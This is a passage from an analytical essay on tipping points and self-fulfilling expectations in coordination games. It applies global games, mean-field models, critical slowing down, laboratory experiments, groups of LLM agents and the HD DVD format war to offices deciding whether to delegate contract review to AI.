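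As revision becomes easier still, both thresholds approach −*b*/2, above which delegating is risk-dominant. Rare mistakes also favour the risk-dominant outcome in the long run, but forward-looking offices start to move as soon as *z* crosses −*b*/2, without waiting for many simultaneous mistakes. With *δ* = 0.5, half of them delegate within 17 months. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) apply this result to firms that can use AI either to replace staff or to assist them, and find that better AI can change which outcome prevails before the old one stops being an equilibrium.

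### Slightly different information about the same conditions

An older theory gives the same threshold without any movement in *z*. In a global game, each player has a slightly different, inexact estimate of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two choices, only the risk-dominant outcome remains as the errors in these estimates shrink to zero.

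An example in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) translates directly to two offices with *b* = 1. Delegating yields *z* + 1 if the other office also delegates, and *z* if it doesn't. Each office has its own estimate of *z*, with a typical error of, say, 0.1. An office whose estimate is below −1 keeps the task whatever the other does. An office whose estimate is slightly above −1 thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. It therefore sees a good chance that the other will keep the task, and so keeps the task too. Calculations from Morris and Shin's equations show that successive steps of this reasoning rule out delegating at estimates below −0.85, −0.75, −0.69 and −0.64. Steps from the other end rule out keeping the task at estimates above −0.15, −0.25, −0.31 and −0.36. As the steps continue, the two sequences converge on −0.5.

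The threshold is the same for a large population. An office exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether its estimate is relatively high or low, so it regards every share of delegating offices as equally likely. It therefore expects half the offices to delegate, and delegating breaks even at *z* + *b*/2 = 0. In Morris and Shin's bank-run model, patient depositors leave their money in when the return is above 0.5. A bank with a return of 0.6 is therefore safe, although a run on it would have been self-fulfilling if everyone had known the return exactly.

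Morris and Shin point out that global games and Frankel and Pauzner's model follow the same logic. In both, people have to coordinate with others who face slightly different conditions, and very small differences are enough to fix the moment of the switch. The others have different estimates in a global game, while in Frankel and Pauzner's model they decide on different dates, when *z* has a different value.

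Policy is easier to assess when only one outcome is possible. Suppose the bank charges depositors 5 per cent for withdrawing early. If everyone knows the return exactly, the charge rules out a run only for returns between about 0.95 and 1, and its effect below 0.95 can't be predicted. If depositors instead have slightly different private estimates of the return, the charge lowers the return needed to prevent a run from 0.5 to about 0.45, according to a calculation from Morris and Shin's model.

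Morris and Shin argue that self-fulfilling beliefs should produce a close link between poor conditions and crises, because people are most pessimistic about one another when conditions are poor. The link is therefore not evidence against such beliefs, though economists sometimes treat it that way. A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that public news moves outcomes by more than its content justifies, because people know that others have heard it too.

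*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that the result extends to any number of players and choices, but which outcome survives may then depend on fine details of the errors. This complication does not arise when the offices are identical and each has two choices.

### When public information brings back several outcomes

Global games require private information to be precise relative to public information. If depositors share a public forecast of the bank's return with a typical error of 0.1, Morris and Shin's condition guarantees a single equilibrium only if the typical error in their private estimates is below about 0.034. If the public error is 0.01, the private error must be below about 0.00035, because the limit shrinks roughly with the square of the public error.

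Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, argue that public information is unlikely to stay vague while private information improves. In their model, people trade a financial asset before deciding whether to attack a currency peg or some other status quo. Traders with better private information trade more aggressively on it, so the price reveals more of what they collectively know. If private errors halve, the error in the price falls to a quarter. The largest private error that guarantees a single equilibrium then falls to a sixteenth, while the actual private error has only halved. Less private noise therefore eventually brings back multiple equilibria, the opposite of the original result.

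They find something similar when people see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking. For the offices, this could be a survey of how many firms use AI review. But the conclusion depends on how traders' information enters the price. If the asset's return is only loosely related to the conditions that matter for the attack, the price stays noisy no matter how much traders know, and there is still a single equilibrium in the limit.

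This objection does not affect Frankel and Pauzner's theorem, which already assumes that everyone sees *z* and *x* exactly. One weakness of the theorem is that it needs dominance regions, and other models with random shocks but no such regions still have several equilibria. For example, if a law required a lawyer to review every contract again, an office that was the only one to delegate might never profit, however good the AI became. The argument starts from high values of *z*, so it would then have no starting point. Frankel and Pauzner also leave open whether their result holds in Krugman's model, where moving costs more when many people move at once.

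### Reasoning many steps ahead

Dominance regions may exist but be so remote that no office expects to see one. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that the actors in their model must make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same, and agree on details such as the pattern of the shocks.

In the two-office example, an office that estimates *z* at −0.4 needs six steps of reasoning to establish that it should delegate if the typical error is 0.1. It needs more than 40 if the error is 0.01, because each step then covers a smaller range of *z*. The theory's prediction is sharpest when errors are tiny, which is also when the reasoning takes the most steps.

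Morris and Shin reply that nobody has to go through these steps. An office that treats every share of delegating offices as equally likely, and chooses accordingly, will behave as the theory predicts. The rule is simple, but the theory does not explain why an office that can see that nobody delegates would adopt it.

In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024), people respond each round to what they think others did in the previous round, so each step of the reasoning becomes a round of actual behaviour. Suppose that *z* is fixed at −0.4, no office delegates at first, and each gets a single private estimate with an error of 0.01. Calculating from the model gives a share of delegating offices that stays below 3 per cent for more than 35 rounds and exceeds 95 per cent a dozen rounds later. Koh and colleagues stress that such a sudden change need not be a jump between equilibria.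 Here there is only one path, and outside conditions stay constant along it.

Their main result is that when people keep learning, they always end up making the risk-dominant choice if the precision of their private information grows more slowly than the square of time. This covers people who receive one new piece of independent evidence each round, because precision then grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the starting point matters again and an initial shock can become self-fulfilling. Precision grows this fast when people meet at random each round and learn everything the other knows. Offices that study only their own results would therefore tend towards the risk-dominant choice, while offices that exchange results widely could stay with whatever the profession happened to do first.

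### One outcome for many players, several for infinitely many

Models of large groups of workers or offices usually treat the population as infinite, so that chance events affecting individuals average out. Such a model, in which each player responds to the average behaviour of the others over time, is a mean-field game. Assuming an infinite population can itself create extra equilibria.

In *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, Hajek and Livesay (2019) study players who choose between two positions until a fixed end date. Players are penalized for being in the minority and for moving quickly. If the number of players is finite and they base their moves on everyone's current position, working backwards from the end date shows that there is exactly one equilibrium. With infinitely many players, the number of equilibria depends on how long the game lasts. From an even split and with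 no random moves, there is one equilibrium if the game lasts less than about 1.57 time units, but their formula gives seven if it lasts 10. The population stays evenly split in one of the seven and moves steadily to one side in two. In the other four, it moves to one side and then swings back, once or twice, because everyone expects it to.

When Hajek and Livesay simulated populations of 400 players who started evenly split, each population moved to one side and stayed there, so the swings did not appear. In a finite population, chance soon puts one side slightly ahead, and players who can see this respond to it. These chance differences therefore help determine the path, as shocks to *z* do in Frankel and Pauzner's model. Hajek and Livesay conjecture, but have not proved, that the only paths to survive in large finite populations are those to which players' best responses return after a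 small disturbance.

Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2021), in *Polarization and coherence in mean field games driven by private and social utility*, add personal preferences. Half of their players prefer each option, and all of them want to end up with the majority. The game again has one equilibrium for any finite number of players, but it can have one, three or five in the infinite limit. In simulations with 30 and 60 players, the majority always ended on the side where it had started. For some settings, however, a longer game led the group to abandon near-consensus for a more divided outcome with lower total utility. In each case, among the outcomes that kept the initial majority, the group reached the one with the highest utility for the players who preferred the other side.

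These results weaken the case for treating every equilibrium of an infinite population as a real possibility, but the uniqueness they establish is fragile. Hajek and Livesay show that if all players in a large finite population followed one of the extra paths, a single player could gain almost nothing by deviating, and this gain shrinks to zero as the population grows. A profession of ten thousand offices would therefore be confined to the single exact equilibrium only if the offices kept an exact count of one another and acted on negligible differences in profit.

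## Whether recovery slows before an expectation-driven switch, and what kind of tipping it is

For identical offices, recovery does not slow before an expectation-driven switch, just as it did not when they looked only at today's payoff. As long as every office expects the others to keep the task in-house, a disturbance shrinks at the same rate, *δ*, at *z* = −0.9 as at *z* = −0.49, just before the offices switch.

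The basin does shrink as *z* rises. According to Frankel and Pauzner's formula for the dividing line, the share of offices that must be delegating to start a general move falls from 92 per cent at *z* = −0.52 to 50 per cent at −0.50 and 8 per cent at −0.48.

The recovery rate stays constant because the offices are identical and none is close to switching. If a few adopt by accident, no others follow until the general move begins. Real offices differ, so some are always close to switching.

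### Varied offices that look ahead

The derivation below is new. It combines the varied tastes in Gordon and colleagues' model with the random reviews in Frankel and Pauzner's. It assumes that *z* and each office's own circumstances do not change, and that offices correctly forecast the share of offices that delegate.

Let *V* be the expected gain from delegating, apart from an office's own circumstances, added up over the time until its next review. Let F(*V*) be the share of reviewing offices that choose to delegate when the expected gain is *V*. Then

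d*x*/d*t* = *δ*[F(*V*) − *x*]

d*V*/d*t* = (*θ* + *δ*)*V* − (*z* + *bx*).

The second equation treats *V* like the price of an asset, as Krugman did with the value of working in the growing industry. When the share is constant, *V* is today's gain multiplied by the discounted length of the commitment. Forward-looking offices therefore have the same equilibria as backward-looking ones, and the fold is in the same place.

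Now suppose that the share rises slightly above the low equilibrium, by an amount *y*, and that everyone expects the excess to fade at some rate λ. The extra gain from delegating is *by* today but shrinks as the excess fades, so over a commitment it is worth

*by*/(*θ* + *δ* + λ).

A backward-looking office would treat the excess as permanent and value it at *by*/(*θ* + *δ*). Forward-looking offices know the excess will fade, so fewer of them follow the accidental adopters.

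Let φ be the strength of the feedback, which is the number of offices that one extra adopter would tempt if the others thought the change was permanent. In symbols, φ = F′(*V*)*b*/(*θ* + *δ*), which equals the quantity *bg* in the backward-looking model. The excess fades at the rate everyone expects only if

λ = *δ*[1 − φ(*θ* + *δ*)/(*θ* + *δ* + λ)].

The solution is the recovery rate of forward-looking offices:

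λ = [√(*θ*² + 4*δ*(*θ* + *δ*)(1 − φ)) − *θ*]/2.

For backward-looking offices it is *δ*(1 − φ). Both rates equal *δ* when there is no feedback, and both reach zero at the fold, where φ = 1. With *δ* = 1 and *θ* = 0.05, they take these values in between:

| Feedback φ | Recovery rate, backward-looking | Recovery rate, forward-looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

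So critical slowing down still occurs at a fold when offices look ahead, but most of it happens in a narrower range just before the fold. If only some offices look ahead, or if offices look only a year or two ahead, the recovery rate lies between the values in the two columns.

The same formula applies to the varied offices of the earlier example, with *δ* = 0.5 and a fold just above *z* = −0.32.

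| *z* | Share that delegates | Recovery rate per year, backward-looking | Recovery rate per year, forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.48 | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| −0.40 | 2.2% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| −0.35 | 4.5% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| −0.32 | 9.8% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

When offices look ahead, the correlation between one year's share and the next rises from 0.62 in the first row to 0.69 in the third. With 16 yearly observations, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.19, so nobody could distinguish this rise from chance.

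Extrapolation is also less reliable when the offices are forward-looking. Suppose an analyst measured the recovery rate exactly at *z* = −0.40 and *z* = −0.35 and extended a straight line through its square, as before. The predicted fold would be at −0.29 if the offices were backward-looking and at −0.23 if they were forward-looking. If *z* rose by 0.05 a year, the first forecast would be half a year late and the second nearly two years late.

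Foresight does not change how far the share eventually moves after a small permanent improvement in *z*, because it leaves the equilibria unchanged. The improvement tempts some offices directly, these tempt others, and the total response is 1/(1 − φ) times the direct one. An improvement of 0.01 eventually raises the share by about 0.3 percentage points at *z* = −0.40 and 0.8 points at −0.35. If the offices stay in the low equilibrium for long enough, measuring how far the share moves after a lasting change in price could therefore reveal a fold that does not show up in recovery times.

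### Leaving before recovery slows

The recovery formula assumes that everyone expects the disturbance to fade. The same two equations may also allow a path on which everyone expects the share to keep growing, and it does. When such a path starts at the low equilibrium, offices can leave it without any disturbance.

An approximate calculation for the varied offices shows that this path first becomes available at about *z* = −0.48. At that point forward-looking offices still recover at a rate of 0.48 a year, compared with 0.50 if nobody influenced anyone. Between there and the fold near *z* = −0.32, the offices can stay or leave, depending on what they expect of one another. Critical slowing down gives warning of the fold, where the offices can no longer stay, but not of the earlier point where they can first leave.

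There is no such range if the offices' tastes differ enough, with a standard deviation above about 0.45. Herrendorf and colleagues found something similar for workers of varied productivity.

Recovery can still slow in that case. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share rises smoothly as *z* improves, but the recovery rate of forward-looking offices falls to 0.14 a year when half of them delegate, and then rises again. An analyst who saw only the first half of this change might predict a sudden switch that could not happen.

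### Traces of a switch that people think possible

A completely unforeseen change in expectations does not affect behaviour beforehand, but if people assign it some probability, they may act differently before it happens.

Suppose the varied offices are at *z* = −0.40 and expect a 5 per cent chance each year of a signal that starts a general move. Some offices that were nearly willing to delegate now do so, because the signal might come while they are still committed to doing the work in-house. In an approximate calculation, this raises the share that delegates from 2.2 to about 3.5 per cent. The recovery rate falls only slightly, from 0.44 to about 0.4 a year.

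The warning therefore appears mainly in the level of *x*, where it is hard to recognise because an ordinary improvement of about 0.03 in *z* would produce the same share. Prices can be more informative, since they may react directly to a possible change, as interest rates do in Obstfeld's account of currency crises.

Krugman's random equilibrium is different again because nobody moves until expectations jump. If an accident lowered the second industry's share from 45 to 44 per cent, it would stay there, provided that workers adjusted their beliefs about the chance of a jump to the new wage gap. The recovery rate is therefore zero throughout the wait, which averages 44 years in the earlier example. An analyst who treated slow recovery as a warning sign would issue a warning at the start of the wait, and the recovery rate would give no reason to change the forecast afterwards.

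### Jumping when another state is better, or when one's own disappears

Catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps under gradual change, has two rules for when a system with two valleys moves from one to the other. Under the delay rule, the system stays in its valley until that valley vanishes. Under the Maxwell rule, it moves as soon as the other valley becomes deeper.

*Temperature and rate effects in damage and decohesion of biological materials* (2022) applies both rules to chains of small units that unfold under strain. A chain unfolds and refolds at the same strain under the Maxwell rule, but at different strains under the delay rule. If the units have a limited ability to cross the barriers between states, the difference between the two strains is between zero and its value under the delay rule.

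*Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (2009) points out that water usually follows the Maxwell rule, boiling at the same temperature at which its vapour condenses. A careful experimenter can create a gap between the two temperatures by heating the liquid past its boiling point without letting it boil. The paper's model ecosystem ordinarily follows the delay rule, but large enough disturbances can make it follow the Maxwell rule instead.

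Backward-looking offices follow the delay rule, while forward-looking offices come close to the Maxwell rule, even though no large disturbance pushes them over the hilltop. For identical offices, the landscape's downhill slope at each share *x* is today's gain from delegating, *z* + *bx*. The valleys at no delegation and full delegation are equally deep when the average gain over all shares from 0 to 1 is zero, which happens at *z* = −*b*/2. Both of Frankel and Pauzner's thresholds approach this point as offices review more often or become more patient.

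Frankel and Pauzner's general formula shows how foresight leads to this result. When no office delegates, an office on the dividing line weighs the gains it would make at every possible share, from 0 to 1. It gives the gain at share *s* a weight proportional to (1 − *s*)^(*θ*/*δ*). With *θ* = 0.05 and a review every two years, the gain at a share of 50 per cent counts 93 per cent as much as the gain at zero. With a review every 200 years, it counts only 0.1 per cent as much. Offices that can revise soon therefore take into account the gains across almost the whole range of shares, while those that must keep their decision for a long time respond mainly to the gains at shares near zero.

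Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, try to resolve a similar puzzle about early warnings in physics. Physicists distinguish first-order transitions such as boiling, where the state jumps, from second-order transitions, where it changes continuously. Critical slowing down is a feature of second-order transitions, but the sudden, hard-to-reverse changes that researchers want to predict look more like first-order ones.

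Hagstrom and Levin use a magnet in a changing external field to explain why a first-order transition gives no warning. The magnet has two stable states pointing in opposite directions. As the field changes direction, the other state becomes the deeper valley, but the magnet's current valley keeps its shape. The magnet therefore recovers from small disturbances at a normal rate, even at the transition point. Recovery slows only if the magnet stays in the shallower valley until that valley is about to disappear. Physicists call this point the spinodal, and it corresponds to the fold.

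A system can stay in the shallower valley for a very long time. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary temperature and pressure, but a high barrier keeps it from changing. Other materials leave early because random thermal motion carries them over the barrier, which is why physicists long had difficulty observing spinodal slowing in experiments.

Hagstrom and Levin expect the slowing to be more common where random motion is weak and the parts of a system have different fixed breaking points. Their example is a bundle of varied fibres under rising load, where cascades of breakage grow before the bundle fails. In a simulation that ended in failure at time 0.25, they compared a model of approaching failure with one without failure. The model without failure fitted better on data up to time 0.10, but the model of approaching failure was clearly better once the data extended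 to 0.15 or later.

They suggest that the same approach could work for political collapse or the sudden adoption of a technology. This is plausible for people who react to what others are doing now, as the fibres react to their present load. But forward-looking offices, unlike fibres, react to what they expect others to do. They can therefore leave near the Maxwell point, where the fibre model gives little sign of failure.

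### Shocks to behaviour and shocks to belief

Besides the usual three mechanisms, some researchers include shock-induced tipping, in which a single large disturbance moves a system into another basin. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) distinguishes it from noise-induced tipping, where the disturbances are small.

*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) describes shock-induced tipping as a fourth mechanism and studies it in a system where heat and sound reinforce each other. A large, abrupt change in conditions sends the system into lasting oscillations. The study contrasts this with rate-induced tipping, which needs no abrupt shock.

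*Phase tipping* (2021) treats tipping caused by a sudden kick as a special case of rate-induced tipping rather than a separate type, because a kick is the extreme case of a fast change. It proposes adding a different type, for systems that move in cycles and can tip only from certain parts of the cycle. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) keeps to the original three classes of bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping.

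A supplier's six-year subsidy that carries the offices past their hilltop is close to shock-induced tipping, because it moves *x* itself. A magazine article that only makes everyone expect AI review changes *V* at once, while *x* starts from where it was.

One could treat the switch as shock-induced tipping in a system with two variables, with the change of expectations as a shock to *V*. An ordinary shock only has to be large enough, whether or not anyone foresees the result, but a self-fulfilling change of expectations must have the right size, because the expectation has to be correct about where it leads. In Krugman's example with 45 per cent of workers in the second industry, the value of moving must jump to 2.2, because only that value leads to the equilibrium that workers expect. If it jumped to 3, they would be acting on future wages that their own moves would not bring about.

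### Where the different switches belong

Forward-looking actors can leave an equilibrium in several ways, each of which resembles one of the established mechanisms to a different degree.

| Switch | What sets the moment | Nearest mechanism | Main difference | Recovery beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay until the fold | The old equilibrium disappears | Bifurcation-induced | None | Slows late if actors vary |
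| Selected threshold | Conditions cross the dividing line | Bifurcation-induced | Both states would remain stable if conditions stopped changing | Constant for identical actors |
| Anticipated threshold | Actors foresee that the old state will end | Bifurcation-induced | Actors leave while the old state is still stable | Constant for identical actors |
| Sunspot switch | A shared signal changes expectations | Noise-induced | No barrier that the shock must be large enough to cross | No trend |

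The selected threshold is the hardest to classify. At the dividing line, the low state meets its own hilltop and vanishes, as at a fold. But the offices' rate of change jumps at the line from −*δx* to *δ*(1 − *x*), so the slope doesn't flatten beforehand and their recovery doesn't slow.

The timing of the anticipated threshold depends on how fast conditions change, so it could also be mistaken for rate-induced tipping. Identical offices that start to delegate at *z* = −0.57 when they foresee a rise of 0.05 a year would start at −0.66 if they foresaw a rise of 0.10. They start sooner because they foresee the faster change, whereas rate-induced tipping happens when a system falls behind changing conditions.

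A sunspot switch resembles noise-induced tipping, as Chekroun and Lucarini describe it, in that the old state is still stable when the actors leave it. However, no barrier determines the risk of a sunspot switch. Whether a signal can cause one depends on whether everyone heeds it, not on how dramatic it is. Measuring the ordinary fluctuations in the share of delegating offices therefore does not show how likely the signal is.

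### Whether expectations need a class of their own

The first argument for treating expectation-driven switching as a separate class is that, inside an overlap, two professions with the same present state, outside conditions and random shocks can still end up in different equilibria. In the systems that Ashwin and colleagues classified, these three things together determine what happens next.

The equations for *x* and *V* show why. The past fixes the starting value of the share *x*, but offices can work out the starting value of *V* only from where they expect the profession to end up. If two endpoints are consistent with the starting share, *V* has two correct values today. None of the three established mechanisms contains a variable that depends on the future in this way.

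Looking ahead does not by itself create this difficulty. Müller, Heitzig and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipation-induced social tipping*, simulated networks of 200 people who can either pollute or stop polluting and who have about ten contacts each. People respond to present pollution, to their contacts' behaviour and to the pollution they anticipate, which they calculate by extending the current trend in a straight line for a fixed number of years.

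When people in the simulation did not look far ahead, their society settled at a single mixture of polluters and non-polluters. Cleaner states could persist for a long time when people looked further ahead. But each person's forecast depends only on the current level of pollution and its trend, so anyone who knows this rule and the present state can calculate the likely future. The usual tipping categories still apply because nobody has to predict other people's forecasts.

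Frankel and Pauzner's theorem gives another reason to doubt the need for a fourth class. If small, persistent shocks always leave a single correct forecast, present conditions again determine behaviour, and a threshold in *z* explains the switch. However, the theorem has demanding conditions, and Frankel and Pauzner proved it for identical actors, so it does not settle when the varied offices would leave between *z* = −0.48 and the fold.

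A critic could also treat a sunspot as just another random shock, but only by including the signal in the description of the system and specifying how people interpret it. The signal's arrival then determines what follows. People's payoffs and the physical conditions don't determine that interpretation, so the same article could lead the offices to delegate in one equilibrium and have no effect in another.

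A mechanism should not be denied its own class just because it can be redescribed, which is a weak reason. Ashwin and colleagues treated rate-induced tipping as distinct even though some cases of it become ordinary bifurcations when measured relative to the moving state. The boundaries between classes also depend on the purpose of the classification. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* mentions an alternative scheme that sorts cases by how quickly the outside input changes compared with the system.

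A separate class is therefore most useful for switches that occur while more than one expectation would prove correct if people shared it. Switches at a foreseen or selected threshold are closer to bifurcation-induced tipping, except that actors leave the old equilibrium before it disappears. Predicting these switches requires knowing the payoffs, how often people can revise their choices and how far ahead they look. For a sunspot switch, even knowing all three fully gives only the range of conditions in which it could happen.

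## What experiments and past coordination shifts show

Laboratory experiments can hold payoffs fixed and change only what people know or hear, so they can show whether expectations alone move a group from one equilibrium to another. Historical cases rarely allow this, because costs, technology and beliefs tend to change together.

### Thresholds with no established practice

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tested whether people behave as global games predict. In groups of 15, people repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky option. The risky option paid only if enough of the group chose it, and the amount it paid varied between decisions. In some sessions everyone saw the exact amount, and in others each person saw a slightly different estimate.

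Sessions with exact public information and sessions with private estimates differed very little, although the theory predicts a single equilibrium only with private estimates. Even with public information, people coordinated on a threshold, taking the risky option once its potential payoff was high enough. These thresholds lay between the global-game prediction and the payoff-dominant outcome, which is best for everybody. They were closer to the prediction when information was private.

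For the offices with *b* = 1, the global-game threshold is *z* = −0.5, and the payoff-dominant rule is to delegate whenever *z* is above −1. Groups like these would therefore start to delegate somewhat below −0.5, earlier than the theory predicts. But the players faced a new payoff each time and had no established practice to abandon.

### Signals that change no payoff

*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. Traders in an experimental market heard announcements that had nothing to do with the value of the goods. The announcements always influenced the outcome in a call market, where traders submit bids without seeing anyone else's and the market clears all at once. They did so only occasionally in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers as they arrive. For the announcements to have an effect, traders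 also had to interpret them the same way.

Traders can see directly from live bids what others are doing, so they need an outside cue less. By the same reasoning, a magazine article about AI contract review should influence offices more when they can't see one another's decisions.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019), in *The Power of Sunspots*, asked how widely people must share a signal for it to affect their choices. Pairs of players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. The middle of the range was the safest choice, but a public random signal drew players away from it. Highly correlated private signals did too, so people may follow an irrelevant signal even when doing so is not an equilibrium.

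Payoffs still limit how much a signal can influence people. In a bank-run experiment, Arifovic and Jiang (2019) found that irrelevant announcements influenced players most when they were very unsure what the others would do. An article would probably matter little to the offices at *z* = −0.05, where delegating is almost safe, and much more near −0.5.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) objects that sunspots cannot explain real runs, because the theory does not predict when people will coordinate on one. The experiments only partly answer this objection, since the researchers chose the signal and when to show it. A forecaster would have to know in advance which article or speech everyone would treat as the signal.

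### Leaving a costly norm

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Preferences then switched to green, one person at a time, at a rate that everyone knew. In the end, everyone would have been better off if the whole society had moved to green.

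Moving was risky because people whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger the more of the society chose that other colour. For someone who prefers green, choosing it pays in the current round once the share of others who choose it exceeds

½ × (1 − benefit of green/maximum penalty).

Andreoni and colleagues call this share the tipping threshold. It is the hilltop of the offices' model, because the advantage of switching also rises linearly here with the share who have switched. With *b* = 1, a threshold of 43 per cent corresponds to *z* = −0.43.

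| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Societies of 10 people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
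| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

A simple model correctly predicted the results in the first four rows for 23 of 24 societies. It assumes that people switch earlier if they believe their example will bring the change forward. It predicts that nearly every society switches if the tipping threshold is below 35 per cent and almost none does if it is much higher. The drop is steep because few people are willing to go first when the threshold is high. With the beliefs that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about 55 per cent of people in the model would go first at a threshold of 30 per cent, but only 1 per cent at 43 per cent.

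Blue remained an equilibrium throughout, since anyone who chose green alone could expect to lose money in that round. The societies that switched therefore left a state that was still stable, without reaching a fold. On the offices' scale, they switched at *z* = −0.30 but not at −0.43. Backward-looking offices would wait until 0, while forward-looking offices that review every two years would start switching at −0.48. People in the experiment looked ahead, but they were more cautious than Frankel and Pauzner's actors. The theorem does not strictly apply, because green never became the dominant choice, but the result suggests that its prediction can overstate how readily people leave an established practice.

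The students took less risk than the theory predicted, whereas the players in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment took more. One likely reason is that the students had seen one another choose blue round after round.

The poll is the clearest evidence that expectations alone can make a group switch. Payoffs were the same as in the baseline, and everyone already knew how fast preferences were changing, so the poll gave little new information about what others wanted, but it made this knowledge public at a particular moment. If the poll had no effect, a difference as large as five switches against none would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, according to a calculation from the table. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports ten switches out of twelve for the poll and public information together, one more than in the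 table.

Faster feedback, however, discouraged people from trying green, because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. A dashboard showing how many offices delegate could therefore slow adoption while few do, whereas a survey of how many would like to delegate could speed it up.

When participants set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, partly to avoid the cost of a transition. A group can therefore strengthen complementarity in response to people who try to leave, so it is not always a fixed feature of a technology. Most people who led a change earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity.

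Andreoni and colleagues predicted switches from payoffs, not from fluctuations in behaviour. They proposed using their set-up to test early-warning signals, but no experiment with people seems to have reported recovery times or autocorrelation before a switch of this kind. Their data are public, so researchers could compare how many rounds a failed attempt at green took to die out in societies that switched and in those that never did.

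### Groups of AI agents

Some recent experiments use language models in place of people. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed 15 AI depositors in a simulated bank for 12 rounds. The bank could survive if they stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to meet large withdrawals. Depositors saw only the bank's overall condition in the previous round and couldn't communicate. Across seven models with five runs each, the bank failed in 77 per cent of runs, including every run with four of the models.

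A similar game, in which lenders decided whether to renew a loan, ended in default in 83 per cent of runs. A crowdfunding game failed in only 23 per cent. Hesitation was less harmful there because backers got their money back if the project did not start.

Expectations can start such a run, but early withdrawals soon force the bank to sell assets cheaply. This weakens its finances and gives the remaining depositors a real reason to leave, so self-fulfilling beliefs don't explain the whole collapse.

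The bank failed much less often, in 26 per cent of runs, when depositors could form a coalition whose members bound themselves to stay. Across the three games, binding agreements worked best when many agents joined early. When agents were paid to commit, only about 30 per cent joined early, compared with 57 to 60 per cent under the two unpaid arrangements.

Two features of the experiment matter for forecasting. First, each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, so the researchers could follow intentions as well as withdrawals. This is closer to observing *V*, the offices' valuation of delegating, than counting withdrawals is. Second, all the depositors in a run used the same model, so they may have reasoned alike and made the same mistakes. Like the offices' shared suppliers, this weakens the protection that large numbers give.

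Other groups of AI agents illustrate the established tipping mechanisms. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), agents exchange messages and can become stuck in agreement on a wrong answer. In a calculation based on the responses of single agents, this state disappears at a fold, when agents accept on average fewer than 6.4 of 31 possible sources. The agents respond to messages they have received, so this is bifurcation-induced tipping.

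*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) started with groups, usually of 24 agents, that agreed completely on one convention. The researchers then added agents committed to another convention, which pushes *x* directly, and looked for the smallest minority that could overturn the consensus. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that chance matters less as groups grow. In small groups, early random choices largely decided which word the group settled on, but above a certain size, every run with a given model and pair of words ended with the same word.

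Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured the width of a basin in communities that started with 25 agents, which had to obtain resources to survive. From many runs, they estimated the average change in population at each size. They found a stable large population and an unstable smaller one, below which the community tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19.0 agents under normal instructions and 5.4 when the instructions removed the value of benevolence. They also analysed critical slowing down, but in a population that can run short of resources rather than one whose agents change their forecasts of one another.

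### The end of HD DVD

In 2007, Blu-ray and Toshiba's HD DVD were competing to replace the DVD. Studios, shops and film buyers all gained from choosing the format that most others would support. On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros., which had released films on both, announced that it would move to Blu-ray alone.

Other companies quickly followed Warner, according to their own announcements. Netflix and the retailer Best Buy sided with Blu-ray on 11 February, and Walmart did so on 15 February. Toshiba gave up HD DVD on 19 February, 46 days after Warner's announcement. Universal and Paramount, the main studios still committed to HD DVD, moved to Blu-ray within days.

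Walmart and Toshiba left HD DVD while Warner was still releasing films on it, as Warner planned to do until the end of May. Sales at the time cannot explain this timing, because most of HD DVD's partners had stayed during 2007, even though Blu-ray discs outsold HD DVDs in the United States by about two to one that year. Walmart and Toshiba therefore left because they expected fewer films and customers later.

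Warner's announcement was not a sunspot, however, because losing a major studio made HD DVD less valuable. The case could be an anticipated threshold if HD DVD would have failed even with the support of all its other partners. If HD DVD could still have survived with that support, the announcement may have coordinated expectations instead. Internal forecasts of HD DVD sales that assumed all the other partners stayed would help distinguish these explanations.

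Critical slowing down would have been almost impossible to measure. There were only a few large partners, and a studio or retailer that left was unlikely to return, so analysts had no series of small departures and recoveries to study.

### Electric cars

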